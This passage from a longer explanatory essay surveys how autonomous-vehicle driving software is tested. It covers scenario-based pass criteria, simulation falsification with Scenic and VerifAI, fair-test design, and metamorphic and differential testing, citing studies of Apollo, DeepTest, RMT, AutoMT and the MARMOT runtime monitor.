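| Apollo never drives on after a stop sign | Reaching the destination |
| Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses | A formula for the school bus law |
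| Cruise's taxi drags the woman it has hit | None, if the test ends at the first collision |
| A car stays behind a slow cyclist for miles of clear road | None, unless the trip has a time limit |

The Cruise case shows how a test's design can hide a fault. Chi and colleagues end each simulation as soon as the car is in a collision, which saves computing time. A simulation of the San Francisco crash that ended this way would have recorded the impact but missed the taxi pulling over with the woman underneath.

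A car that passes all these checks on a million simulated drives has avoided these faults on those drives, with the thresholds and simulated traffic the tester chose. It may still have other faults, such as trailing the cyclist. A time limit would catch that, but a limit that suits a clear, straight road would also fail a car that rightly waited behind the cyclist through a series of blind bends. The tester therefore has to set the limit for a particular road.

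## Can correct behaviour be defined one scenario at a time?

A scenario-based oracle can include a time limit for overtaking because its pass criteria apply only to one described situation. For example, a tester could describe a slow cyclist on two miles of straight, empty road and require the car to overtake before that stretch ends, leaving a gap of 1.5 metres. The tester can rerun the test with a different cyclist speed or lane width, as long as the criteria still make sense.

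### Three levels of description

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguished three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range, sometimes with the probability of each value. A concrete scenario fixes a single value for every parameter, so that a simulator or a test track can run it. For a cut-in on a motorway, with made-up numbers, the levels could look like this:

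| Level | Description of the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | The ego vehicle is in the left lane. A slower car moves over from the right lane in front of it. |
| Logical | Ego vehicle's speed: 25–35 m/s. Other car: 5–15 m/s slower. Gap when it enters the lane: 5–60 m. |
| Concrete | Ego vehicle's speed: 30 m/s. Other car: 10 m/s slower. Gap: 25 m. |

If speeds vary in steps of 1 m/s and distances in steps of 1 metre, this logical scenario contains 6,776 concrete scenarios. Adding two more parameters with ten values each, such as the rain and the duration of the lane change, would raise the number to 677,600. Such a grid can also miss cases more dangerous than any it includes, according to research cited in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023).

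None of the three descriptions specifies what the ego vehicle should do. Menzel and colleagues point out that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when someone adds the expected behaviour. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, requires each test case to include the expected behaviour, along with "acceptable variations".

A self-driving car can't fairly be required to avoid every collision when another car cuts in, because some cut-ins leave too little room to brake. Suppose the other car is 10 m/s slower and holds its speed, while the self-driving car reacts in half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s². The gap shrinks by 5 metres before braking starts and by another 6.25 metres during braking, so it must be at least 11.25 metres to begin with. If it is only 8 metres, the self-driving car will hit the other car unless it swerves or started to slow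 down earlier. Testers therefore have to separate avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, which UN Regulation 157 does with a model of a human driver.

A stricter criterion also has to match the scenario. With a gap of 25 metres, braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough, so a tester could reasonably fail a car that brakes at 7 m/s² and startles the driver behind. But with a gap of 12 metres, the car has to brake at about 7 m/s² to avoid a collision.

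### Describing a scenario in Scenic

A program in Scenic, the language of the ScenicRules benchmark, defines which scenes are possible and how likely each one is, and the computer draws concrete scenes from that distribution. A program for bumper-to-bumper traffic, for example, might specify how the distances between cars vary and pick the location at random from a city's three-lane roads.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Scenic to test Apollo. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates partway. The program fixes where both of them start and has the pedestrian walk at 1 m/s. Three parameters vary, with every value in the range equally likely:

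- The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the start.
- The pedestrian walks 4 to 7 metres before hesitating.
- The hesitation lasts 1 to 3 seconds.

The pass criterion is a temporal-logic formula that requires the car and the pedestrian always to be more than 2.5 metres apart, measured in the simulator from centre to centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its sides are 0.95 metres from it, so the pedestrian's centre must stay about 0.4 metres from the bumper but about 1.5 metres from the side.

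Falsification means searching for a case that breaks the specification. The program VerifAI draws values for the parameters, runs the simulation, computes the robustness value and stores the result. It can use earlier results to choose the next values, but in this study it just drew them from the Scenic distribution. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% broke the criterion. The unsafe tests were mostly in one region of the parameter ranges, but Fremont and colleagues found no simple rule that would have let them predict the failures from a few hand-picked tests.

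### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont and colleagues then ran seven of the tests on a real track in California, with Apollo driving a Lincoln MKZ and a motor pulling a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do about 25 runs, so it matters which tests are chosen.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Runs that broke the criterion |
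|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with parameters close to those of unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with parameters close only to those of safe tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 62.5% of their track runs, and tests that were safe in simulation were safe in 93.3%. The simulator was useful for finding dangerous tests, though seven tests of a single scenario are a small sample. It was much less accurate for individual runs. In one test, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one of the track runs. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across track runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

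In one of the six unsafe runs, the car hit the pedestrian dummy after its software failed to detect it for at least a second. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, the software kept switching between giving way and going first.

The track runs also show a weakness in the criterion. The run with a collision had a robustness value of −0.44, but two runs without one had worse values, −0.56 and −0.92. Because the criterion measures distance between centres, a close pass at the side can score worse than hitting someone with the front bumper. Fremont and colleagues planned to measure between surfaces instead, which would fix this. But the criterion would still pass a car that cut across 3 metres in front of a pedestrian who had right of way, because it considers only distance.

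### Who writes the pass criterion?

Testers take scenarios from several kinds of source, and most of these supply a situation without a complete standard for judging it.

Crash reports come closest to supplying both a scenario and the correct behaviour in it, since the car should avoid the crash. NHTSA has sorted crashes into types by what happened just before them, and researchers use its list to choose which situations to test. The ScenicRules benchmark also took some of its scenes from crash reports. But the fact that a crash happened doesn't show whether a good driver would have avoided it, so the tester still has to work that out.

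A concrete traffic rule can supply both a situation and a criterion. For example, "Do not enter the junction on red" describes a junction with a red light and what the car must not do there. Vehicle approval regulations are another source. A carmaker derived logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN regulation, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025). But the European Commission leaves the pass criteria for its list of parking scenarios to the approval authority.

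Experts can invent a scenario and write its criterion themselves, as Fremont and colleagues did with the hesitating pedestrian and the figure of 2.5 metres. This approach is flexible, but the criterion depends on the experts' judgement and on what they can measure.

Recorded traffic supplies many realistic situations. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) contains concrete scenarios for lane-keeping systems, taken from recordings of motorway traffic. It notes that the outcome of such a scenario is undefined because nobody has specified how the car under test will behave. The recorded driver's response would be a poor standard for judging whether that car behaved correctly.

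Language models can now draft scenarios from a description. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that also tries to keep the danger avoidable. The model writes a temporal-logic specification in which every clause names the vehicle it may change and the vehicles whose movements it may use. For a cut-in, some clauses make the attacking car enter the lane at an unsafe gap, and others make the ego vehicle respond. A program checks that the clauses follow these restrictions and sends any errors back to the model to correct.

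Without these restrictions, the program could adjust both cars at once to satisfy all the clauses. The clauses that keep the ego vehicle safe could then push the attacker back until it no longer cut in, or the attacker could chase the ego vehicle as it tried to get away. The program therefore works out the attack first, against an ego vehicle that does not react. It then fixes the attacker's path and looks for a response that begins only after the attack has become visible. In one example, the ego vehicle avoids the collision by braking at 2.8 m/s², so a driving system that crashes in this scenario has failed a test that was possible to pass.

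The method used written descriptions to produce at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 NHTSA crash types that the public data could represent. Its share of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than that of a weighted sum of objectives tuned for each type. However, the language model does not write the fixed standard used to make the final judgement for each type of scenario. A person still has to decide what counts as an unsafe gap and what counts as a legitimate response.

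*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that uses a language model, in this case to refine scenario templates and add disturbances such as fog. The system then applies hand-written thresholds to determine whether the run with the disturbances is too much worse than the run without them. Gu and colleagues describe the result as a sign of inconsistent behaviour, not a complete oracle.

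Many scenario tests have no criterion of their own. The search tool by Cheng and colleagues varies routes, starting times, weather and traffic-light timing, but typically checks for general failures such as collisions. The scenarios then only determine which situations to test, while the oracle is still property-based and misses the same faults as before.

### Testing the decision to go

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) defines criteria for a small family of scenarios and calculates which tests are fair. In each test, the ego vehicle has to decide whether to wait or go as it joins a main road, changes lanes, or crosses a junction with a give-way sign or traffic lights.

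Except at traffic lights, where the light replaces the approaching traffic, the calculation involves three vehicles. The ego vehicle approaches the point where its path meets that of a second vehicle, which has priority and is travelling at the speed limit. A third vehicle is standing still beyond that point, in the ego vehicle's path. Waiting is safe if the ego vehicle can still stop in time. Going is safe if two conditions hold:

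x<sub>a</sub> ≥ v<sub>l</sub> · T and x<sub>f</sub> ≥ B

- x<sub>a</sub> is the distance of the approaching vehicle from the meeting point, and v<sub>l</sub> is its speed.
- T is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach that point at full acceleration.
- x<sub>f</sub> is the distance from the meeting point to the stationary vehicle.
- B is the ego vehicle's braking distance from the speed it has reached by then.

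Apollo's car takes 3.7 seconds to cover 10 metres from a standstill, and reaches 5.8 m/s. For the car to go safely when another vehicle is approaching at 15 m/s, that vehicle has to be at least 56 metres away, and the stationary vehicle ahead has to be about 8 metres past the meeting point. These distances are for the worst case, because a slower approaching vehicle or a moving vehicle ahead would make it easier to go safely. Li, Sifakis and colleagues varied the two distances around these values, where the right choice changes from waiting to going.

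The oracle checked for collisions and four other faults: sharing the conflict area with another vehicle, stopping inside it, entering it on red, and still being in it when the side road's light turned green. It also recorded whether the car waited or went. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware, and the driving software built into the simulators CARLA and LGSVL.

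| Manoeuvre | Tests | Tests with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a main road | 4,687 | 17% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 21% |
| Crossing at a give-way sign | 3,622 | 50% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 35% |

Altogether, 3,962 of the 14,506 tests revealed a defect. The tests concentrated on the hardest decisions, so this is not an estimate of how often these systems fail in ordinary driving. At give-way signs, most of the defects were violations of the rules about the conflict area, and only 6% of the tests ended in a collision. More than half of the defects in lane changes were failures of Apollo's software.

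One of Apollo's faults shows why the choice of values matters. The car was standing at the edge of a main road with at least 90 metres of free road ahead. When the approaching vehicle started 85 metres away, Apollo waited, and when it started 95 metres away, Apollo went first. Both choices were safe. At 90 metres, Apollo set off just as the other vehicle reached the junction and drove into its side. Only 8 of Apollo's 1,002 merging tests ended in a collision, so a tester who picked a few distances at random would probably have missed this fault.

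Whether a car's driving counts as correct can depend on the criteria. Autoware did not change lanes in any of its 381 lane-change tests, even when it had plenty of room. Li, Sifakis and colleagues recorded no defects in these tests, because waiting was safe. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, published in 2025, the same researchers counted the behaviour as a failure to make progress, because their criteria now covered performance as well as safety.

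The later paper also argues that many other test methods are unfair to the car. In one study of a tool that uses scripted traffic to provoke accidents, a manual check found that the scripted vehicles had caused 151 of 192 accidents. Tests can also be too easy. If a car's speed and distance from a green light let it drive straight through, passing the test doesn't show whether it would have stopped for a red one. The researchers therefore want each test to be passable, but only if the car changes its speed.

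### Can a list of scenarios cover all driving?

A list of scenarios, like a list of rules, can be incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation. Menzel and colleagues write in a footnote that they consider a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles impossible. The two lists can also have the same gaps. If the engineers who left jaywalking pedestrians out of Uber's system design had also written its test scenarios, they would probably have left jaywalkers out of the scenarios too. Crash reports and recorded traffic are valuable partly because they come from outside the development team.

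A logical scenario can also leave out ordinary cases without anyone noticing. An illustration in *SceML* (2021) describes a car turning right across the path of a bicycle moving at between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s, which is slower than most people walk. A tester could run a million concrete scenarios from this range and never include a cyclist at a normal speed.

The best reply to the objection is that driving may consist of a limited number of basic situations. Li, Sifakis and colleagues divide any route into stretches of plain road, merges and crossings, and argue that only a few nearby vehicles matter in each. They cite a proof that, under certain assumptions about the software, a car that drives safely through each part will drive safely along the whole route. A tester could then check the hardest cases of each kind of situation and infer that the car would also handle the easier ones, so the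 results would cover far more driving than the tests themselves.

The inference requires software that is consistent in two ways, but most of the systems the researchers tested were not. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) extended the tests to four learned systems, bringing the total to eight. A system that passes a hard test should also pass easier versions of it, but five of the eight, including all the learned ones, sometimes passed a hard test and failed an easier version. In lane changes, Apollo did this in 3.9% of tests.

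A system that completes a manoeuvre should also complete it when started from any point along the way. CARLA's built-in driver crossed a junction safely after approaching it at 5 m/s. Partway through that run, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the other vehicle was about 21 metres from the conflict area. In a new test started from exactly that point, the driver accelerated more gently and collided. None of the eight systems met this requirement when accelerating, and only LGSVL's met it when braking.

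These results seriously weaken the coverage argument for the systems tested. The researchers conclude that developers should design driving software to be consistent, but doubt that systems based on a single learned network can be. Commercial systems may be more consistent than these open-source ones, but a tester would have to show that before relying on the coverage argument.

The argument is also limited because the tests assume that other road users obey the traffic rules and that there are no temporary roadworks. These assumptions exclude the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars drove into, and probably the pedestrian in Tempe. A tester could add a family of scenarios for roadworks, but would first have to recognise the need for it.

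A large number of scenarios doesn't guarantee good coverage, because many of them may test the same thing. One tool generated 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those accidents were distinct. The others differed in details that should not have affected how the car drove. Random routes also leave gaps in coverage. The ten maps built into CARLA contain only two roundabouts, so a car that drives around them at random will rarely encounter one.

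### What companies do and what they lack

Companies already use scenarios to check new software versions, as Sber did with its ten basic ones. Even a set that covers only a small part of driving can show that a change has broken something that used to work.

It is harder to argue that enough testing has been done. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established car company. Four of them proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five people then rated each question's importance and urgency from 1 to 5. Two questions tied for the highest average, 4.4: how the move from separate modules to a single learned network changes testing, and how to argue that the testing of such a network is complete. Whether simulations are realistic enough to trust came next, at 4.2. The completeness question for self-driving systems in general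 averaged only 3.4, so the practitioners seem more worried about learned networks than about the endless number of scenarios. With five raters from one company, though, small differences in these averages mean little.

Song and colleagues then searched for research on the two top questions. Of 1,389 papers, 16 were relevant to testing methods for single-network systems and one to completeness. All 16 were mainly about generating difficult scenarios. A company can therefore choose among many ways to generate dangerous cut-ins, but has very little research to help it decide when to stop testing or what behaviour to accept.

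The practitioners who discussed the papers thought one of the methods, CoCoMagic, could support their checks on new software versions. It runs two versions of the software through the same pairs of scenes. It uses rules for how driving should change from one scene in a pair to the other, and looks for cases where one version breaks those rules more badly than the other version does. Testers don't have to write a separate pass criterion for every scene.

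## How can comparing two runs reveal a fault when no right answer is known?

CoCoMagic's rules for how driving should change between two scenes are metamorphic relations. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should change, if at all, when its input changes in a known way. The tester runs a source test, alters its input to make a follow-up test, and checks whether the two outputs fit the relation.

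A program that computes sines is the standard example. Few people know the sine of 1.3, but *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) lists two facts that hold for every x: sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), and sin(−x) = −sin(x). If the program returns 0.9636 for 1.3 and 0.9412 for 1.3 + 2π, at least one answer is wrong, although the test doesn't show which.

A sine program that breaks either relation has a fault, but satisfying them proves very little, because a wrong program can do so too. A program that returns 0.5 for every input satisfies the first relation but fails the second. A program that always returns 0 satisfies both, as does one that always returns twice the sine.

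A relation can also be an inequality. A route planner should never find a better route after someone tells it to avoid toll roads, because the toll-free route was available all along. Researchers who tested Google Maps with relations like this found many faults, including a 4.9-mile route between two points in almost the same place.

The relations for sines and routes follow from mathematics, but in driving a person has to decide what should stay the same and how much the rest may change.

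### The same road in different weather

Tian and colleagues tested three networks, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, that had done well in a competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network uses camera images to predict a steering angle of up to 25 degrees left or right. DeepTest changed the brightness or contrast of the images, blurred, shifted, rotated or stretched them, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters. It also searched for combinations of changes that activated parts of the network that earlier images had not.

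The strictest relation would require exactly the same steering angle for the altered image and the original. Almost any network would break it, because small changes in the pixels shift the output a little. The tester would get a huge number of false alarms about harmless differences.

One remedy is to allow a small difference between the two angles, which is what Zhang and colleagues did. Tian and colleagues chose a different test:

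(θ<sub>label</sub> − θ<sub>new</sub>)² ≤ λ · MSE

- θ<sub>label</sub> is the human label, the steering angle that counts as correct for the original image.
- θ<sub>new</sub> is the network's angle for the altered image.
- MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images.
- λ is a tolerance that the tester chooses.

This test mainly compares one run with a human answer, rather than with another run. The network's angle for the original image affects the result only through the average error. The test therefore needs labelled images, which metamorphic testing is meant to avoid, but they also let it catch a network that makes the same mistake on both images. A fault it reports may have nothing to do with the fog or rain, because a network that was already far off on the original image will probably fail on the altered one too.

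The test also allows a less accurate network to deviate further from the label. Tian and colleagues scale the steering angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, which gives Rambo a mean squared error of 0.05 and Epoch one of 0.10. With λ = 5, Rambo's angle may differ from the label by up to 12.5 degrees and Epoch's by up to 17.7. Front wheels turned 12 degrees the wrong way would take a car out of its lane almost at once.

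Some alterations change the right answer. A photograph rotated by 30 degrees, for example, may no longer match its original label. For simple alterations, Tian and colleagues therefore counted only those that changed the network's mean squared error by no more than a second threshold, ε. This excludes unfair tests, but it also excludes alterations that the network consistently handles badly, which are the ones a tester would most want to examine.

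The number of reports depends heavily on λ. These are the totals for the three networks, with ε = 0.03 for the simple alterations:

| λ | Simple alterations | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 1,483 | 5,452 |
| 5 | 330 | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 3 | 63 | 2,801 |

Every row uses the same networks and the same method of altering the images, so neither 23,391 nor 3 is a count of faults. The number of fog reports falls much more slowly, which suggests that many of the errors in fog were large.

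With λ = 5, DeepTest made 6,339 reports, including 820 from the search for combinations. Rambo in fog accounted for 4,112 of them, which may be one weakness counted thousands of times. Tian and colleagues judged 130 of the reports, about 2%, to be false alarms. For simple alterations, 27 out of 330 were false alarms, or 8%. They describe this check as subjective and approximate, and nobody outside the team repeated it. The check also doesn't show how many unsafe predictions stayed within the tolerance.

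Tian and colleagues also used the altered images for training. After they added foggy and rainy images to Epoch's training data, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in artificial fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in artificial rain.

Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's fog looks like smoke mixed into a darkened photograph, and its rain like lines drawn on top. When a network fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network is faulty or the image is unrealistic. Zhang's team trained an image generator on YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to turn sunny scenes into snowy or rainy ones that look far more real. But a careful driver also slows down in heavy snow, and a relation that compares only steering cannot detect a car that fails to slow down.

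### Stray lidar points

One relation for Apollo's lidar software is harder to dispute. The lidar produces more than a million points a second, each marking a place where the laser hit something. The software first discards the points outside a "region of interest", the roads and junctions on its map. A neural network then looks for obstacles among the remaining points. Adding points outside the region should therefore never make an obstacle inside it disappear.

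In early 2018, researchers tested this on lidar data that Baidu had recorded in real traffic. They took 1,000 frames, each a single snapshot of the surroundings, and added random points outside the region, like those that dust, insects or sensor noise might produce. They did this three times, with a different number of points each time.

| Points added to each frame | Failures in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
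| 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 335 |

A frame normally contains more than 100,000 points, so adding 1,000 increases the total by less than 1%. In one frame, adding ten points made a pedestrian disappear from the results. In another, adding 1,000 points made three cars disappear.

The check was weaker than the relation, which requires every obstacle from the original frame to appear again in the altered one. The researchers only counted obstacles, and failed a pair if the number had fallen. Every failure was a real violation, because a lower count means at least one obstacle is missing. But if the software finds two cars and a cyclist in the original frame, then two cars and a non-existent pedestrian in the altered one, the count is three both times and the pair passes, even though the cyclist is missing. The true numbers of violations could therefore be higher than those in the table.

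The researchers reported the problem to Baidu eight days before the fatal crash in Tempe, which involved different software. Apollo's team confirmed the problem the day after the crash. The violation is stronger evidence of a fault than DeepTest's reports, because the relation follows from Apollo's own description of its filter and doesn't require anyone to decide how much a steering angle may vary.

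It is less clear how much the fault would affect driving, because the researchers did not test the next stage of the software, which tracks obstacles across frames. At roughly ten frames a second, the tracker might fill in a pedestrian who disappears for a single frame. But a cloud of dust could affect many frames in a row.

### Relations from traffic rules

Traffic rules are an obvious source of relations for the car's driving as a whole. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents RMT, a program that accepts relations as if-then rules in plain English. One rule requires the car to slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. RMT pastes a pedestrian into a road photograph, runs a network on both versions, and compares the speeds the network predicts.

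They tested three networks with seven rules and 942 photographs. The table gives the share of image pairs that broke five of the rules.

| Change to the image | Expected response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down | 55% | 9% | 13% |
| Add a pedestrian at the roadside | Slow down by at least 30% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Turn day into night | Slow down | 93% | 29% | 24% |
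| Remove the lane lines | Steer the same way | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Replace buildings with trees | Steer the same way | 1% | 42% | 0% |

In ordinary testing on unaltered photographs, the three networks had almost identical average steering errors, between 2.65 and 2.73 degrees. The relation in the last row, which swaps buildings for trees, added the finding that VGG16's steering probably depended partly on the buildings. Some of the effect may come from the image generator, since people rated these pictures as the least realistic in the study.

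The first two rows use the same photographs and differ only in whether the rule requires a slowdown of at least 30%. That requirement raises VGG16's failure rate from 9% to 96%, and a 10% minimum would raise it to 89%, because most of the slowdowns were tiny. Without a minimum, the rule is too lenient. A network that ignored the pedestrian and changed its prediction at random would still pass about half the time, and Epoch did slightly worse than that. But the driver handbook behind the rule gives no percentage. It only advises people to slow down and be ready to stop when pedestrians are close to the road, and the right percentage surely depends on the car's initial speed.

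Deng and colleagues also asked people recruited online, nearly all with at least a year's driving experience, to rate VGG16's predictions from 1 (pretty unreasonable) to 7 (pretty reasonable). The raters did not know which predictions had broken a rule. For most of the rules, the median rating of the rule-breaking predictions was 6, so the raters generally found the supposed mistakes reasonable. Deng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people regarded the violations as potential errors. The ratings do not support this conclusion, but they are only weak evidence against it, because violations made up about 5% of the sampled pairs for the two pedestrian rules in the table.

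Language models can now write the relations. In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave three models 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules. The models turned each rule into a statement of where the car is, what to add or change, and how the car should respond. The system then kept the draft that did best on a consistency check. Another model described recorded drives so that the system could match each one to a suitable relation, and image and video generators made the altered version of the drive.

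Three testing experts rated about 94% of the relations as matching the traffic rule. Two of the relations they criticised show how easily a plausible one can fail:

- If a 50 km/h sign appears, the car should slow down. This is wrong if the car is already doing 40.
- If a green light appears, the car should keep its current speed. This is wrong if the car is standing still.

One of RMT's seven rules required a car to slow down at any speed limit sign, even where slowing down made no sense. AutoMT tries to avoid such cases by matching each relation only to drives where it makes sense.

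The altered drives were a bigger problem than the relations. Only 41% of the German follow-up tests and 48% of the Californian ones were valid, mainly because the image tools often failed to make the requested change. Nine relations written by people gave 50% and 39%, so replacing the language models with people would not have solved the problem.

Liang and colleagues then showed 118 valid pairs to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the network's predicted motion was reasonable.

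| | Drivers found the motion unreasonable | Drivers found it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The relation was broken | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| The relation was satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The relations' results matched the drivers' judgements in 66.2% of cases. About a third of the alarms were false, and the relations missed about 39% of the motions the drivers objected to. The drivers often disagreed with one another, so their judgement is an imperfect standard.

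In one of the missed cases, AutoMT had added a red light and the car slowed down but did not stop. The traffic rule requires drivers to stop, but AutoMT's relations allow only four responses (slow down, keep going as before, turn left and turn right), so the rule had become "slow down". In one of the false alarms, the car kept its speed after snow appeared, and the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough for that.

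### Searching for the worst violations

DeepTest and RMT test networks on separate images, so they cannot show whether an odd prediction would cause trouble a few seconds later. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested a complete driving system, InterFuser, in the CARLA simulator. They took 13 relations from earlier papers and gave them numerical limits. Some relations require the car to slow down by at least 20%, for example when a pedestrian appears ahead or day turns to night. Others require its steering to stay within one degree when fog thickens or something about the other road users changes.

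A simulation takes about two minutes, so it matters which pairs of scenes the program tries. It keeps a collection of scenes and another of changes, combines them, and builds new candidates from those that produced the largest violations. With a budget of 200 simulations, it found 83% more distinct violations on average than a standard genetic algorithm and 87% more than random choice. Counting only fairly serious violations that differed clearly from one another, it found 3.8 per run, compared with about two for the other methods.

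None of the methods found a violation of the relations about weather and steering. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest this may be because InterFuser steers reliably in fog and rain.

Three safety specialists reviewed the 50 most severe violations and rated how strongly they agreed that each test involved a safety risk. Their average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. But the specialists saw only violations, with diagrams that marked where each occurred. Their ratings suggest that the worst violations are serious, but cannot show how often milder ones are false alarms.

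That matters because some of the 13 relations are doubtful. One requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when the obstacle gets bigger. Another requires the same steering when the car starts from a different position. Most drivers would steer further around a lorry than around a motorcycle, so a car that drives well would break the first relation, and a better search would only find such false alarms sooner.

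### Checking a relation while the car drives

A relation can also provide warnings on the road, where no label exists for what the camera sees. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that alters each camera image and runs the driving network again on the altered version. Only the output from the original image controls the car. If the two outputs violate the relation, the network may be unreliable in that situation, and the car could slow down or hand control to a person.

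Under four of the monitor's five relations, the steering should stay about the same after the monitor darkens the image, raises its contrast, blurs it or adds noise. For the fifth, the monitor flips the image from left to right, which should reverse the steering. If the network steers 5 degrees right for the original and 4 degrees left for the mirror image, the mismatch is 1 degree. The monitor averages out brief spikes and raises an alarm when the mismatch is more than 10% above the highest value from a set of normal laps.

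The mirror relation can expose a fault that the other four would miss. A network that always steers 5 degrees left satisfies those four because it gives the same answer when the image is darkened or blurred. For the mirror image it should steer 5 degrees right, but it still steers 5 degrees left, so it is off by 10 degrees. A network that always steers straight ahead would still pass all five, just as the program that always returns 0 satisfies both relations for sines.

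Ayerdi and colleagues tried the monitor on a small rover that follows coloured tape on two indoor tracks at up to 0.4 metres per second. When they gave the rover badly trained networks, the mirror relation raised an alarm in every run that ended off the track. It did less well when the network was sound but the camera's view was disturbed. With filters such as artificial fog, it raised an alarm in 35% of the runs on one track and 65% on the other. With physical changes such as an obstacle or covered tape, the figures were 44% and 56%. One reason may be that the filters usually drove the rover off the track within a few seconds, which left little time to raise an alarm. On normal laps, the relation raised no false alarms on the first track and had a false alarm rate of 10% on the second.

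The results were different for another network in a simulator, where the mirror relation caught only 43% of the departures caused by faulty networks, while raising the contrast caught 88%. Both relations gave false alarms in 20% of the normal driving. A developer would therefore have to test which relation works for a particular system, and test again when the system changes.

The mirror relation is also hard to apply to real traffic. Ayerdi and colleagues designed it for lane keeping and note that it does not hold for overtaking, which is usually allowed on only one side. A mirror image of an ordinary two-way road would show the car driving on the wrong side, where reversing the original steering may not be the right response.

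### When the right answer changes too

Testers can also change more than they meant to. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland tested drone control software in a simulated world by rotating everything around the drone. They meant to change only the direction, so they expected the drone to behave the same way, but in some orientations it had trouble landing. They had rotated all the objects but not the sun, so a shadow now fell on the landing pad.

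The two scenes were not equivalent, so the relation did not apply as written. The failure was still real, because drones have to land on pads with shadows on them. The researchers fixed it with a vision sensor that was less sensitive to light. A broken relation is often a good reason to examine a test, even if it does not show whether the software was wrong.

A relation between two runs is itself a small specification. For example, a tester might specify that the colour of a cyclist's jacket shouldn't affect how the car drives. That is reasonable for most cyclists, but changing a pedestrian's jacket to fluorescent yellow may make the person look like a road worker or a school crossing guard, and a careful driver might well slow down. The relation then needs an exception, as many traffic rules do.

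Writing a relation is still much easier than writing a full specification. The tester doesn't have to decide how closely a car may pass a cyclist, only that the cyclist's jacket should not affect the distance. For the same reason, the method misses many faults. A car that passes too closely, or trails a slow cyclist for miles along an empty road, will satisfy the relation as long as it does the same whatever the cyclist is wearing.

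Testers can catch some of these faults with relations that require the car's behaviour to change between runs. If the oncoming lane is busy in the first run and empty for a long distance in the second, the car should be more willing to overtake in the second. The car that never overtakes would fail this test. But the tester would have to decide how empty the lane must be and how soon the car should go, the same decisions that made the full specification difficult.

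### Comparing several systems

Differential testing gives the same input to several systems and looks for disagreement. Tian and colleagues describe DeepXplore, an early tool of this kind that searches for inputs that make similar neural networks behave differently. The tester does not need to write a relation or check whether altering an image changes the right answer. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the method needs at least two systems that do the same job.

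Disagreement between systems does not prove that one is wrong, because more than one choice may be acceptable, as with the three planners in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*. If nine systems wait at a junction and one goes, the one that went may have judged the gap correctly while the others were too cautious.

Agreement can also mislead, because similar systems may share a fault. Ayerdi and colleagues provide some evidence of this by comparing their monitor with an "ensemble" of ten networks that had the same design but different random starting points and somewhat different selections of training data. The ensemble raised an alarm when the ten steering angles were too far apart. On the rover, it caught 53% of the departures caused by faulty networks on one track and 33% on the other, while the mirror relation caught them all. In the simulator, it caught 22%, about half as many as the mirror relation,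 but raised no false alarms.

For each fault, all ten networks had learned under the same faulty conditions, such as wrong labels in the training data, so they may have agreed on some wrong answers. Systems from different companies should share fewer faults, so differential testing would probably work better on them than it did in this experiment. However, rival companies rarely have access to each other's software.

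Every developer has the previous version of its own software, so differential testing is a natural way to check an update. Before Waymo released the version that drove past stopped school buses, running the old and new software through the right scene could have shown the old one waiting and the new one moving off. Someone would still have had to recognise that waiting was correct.

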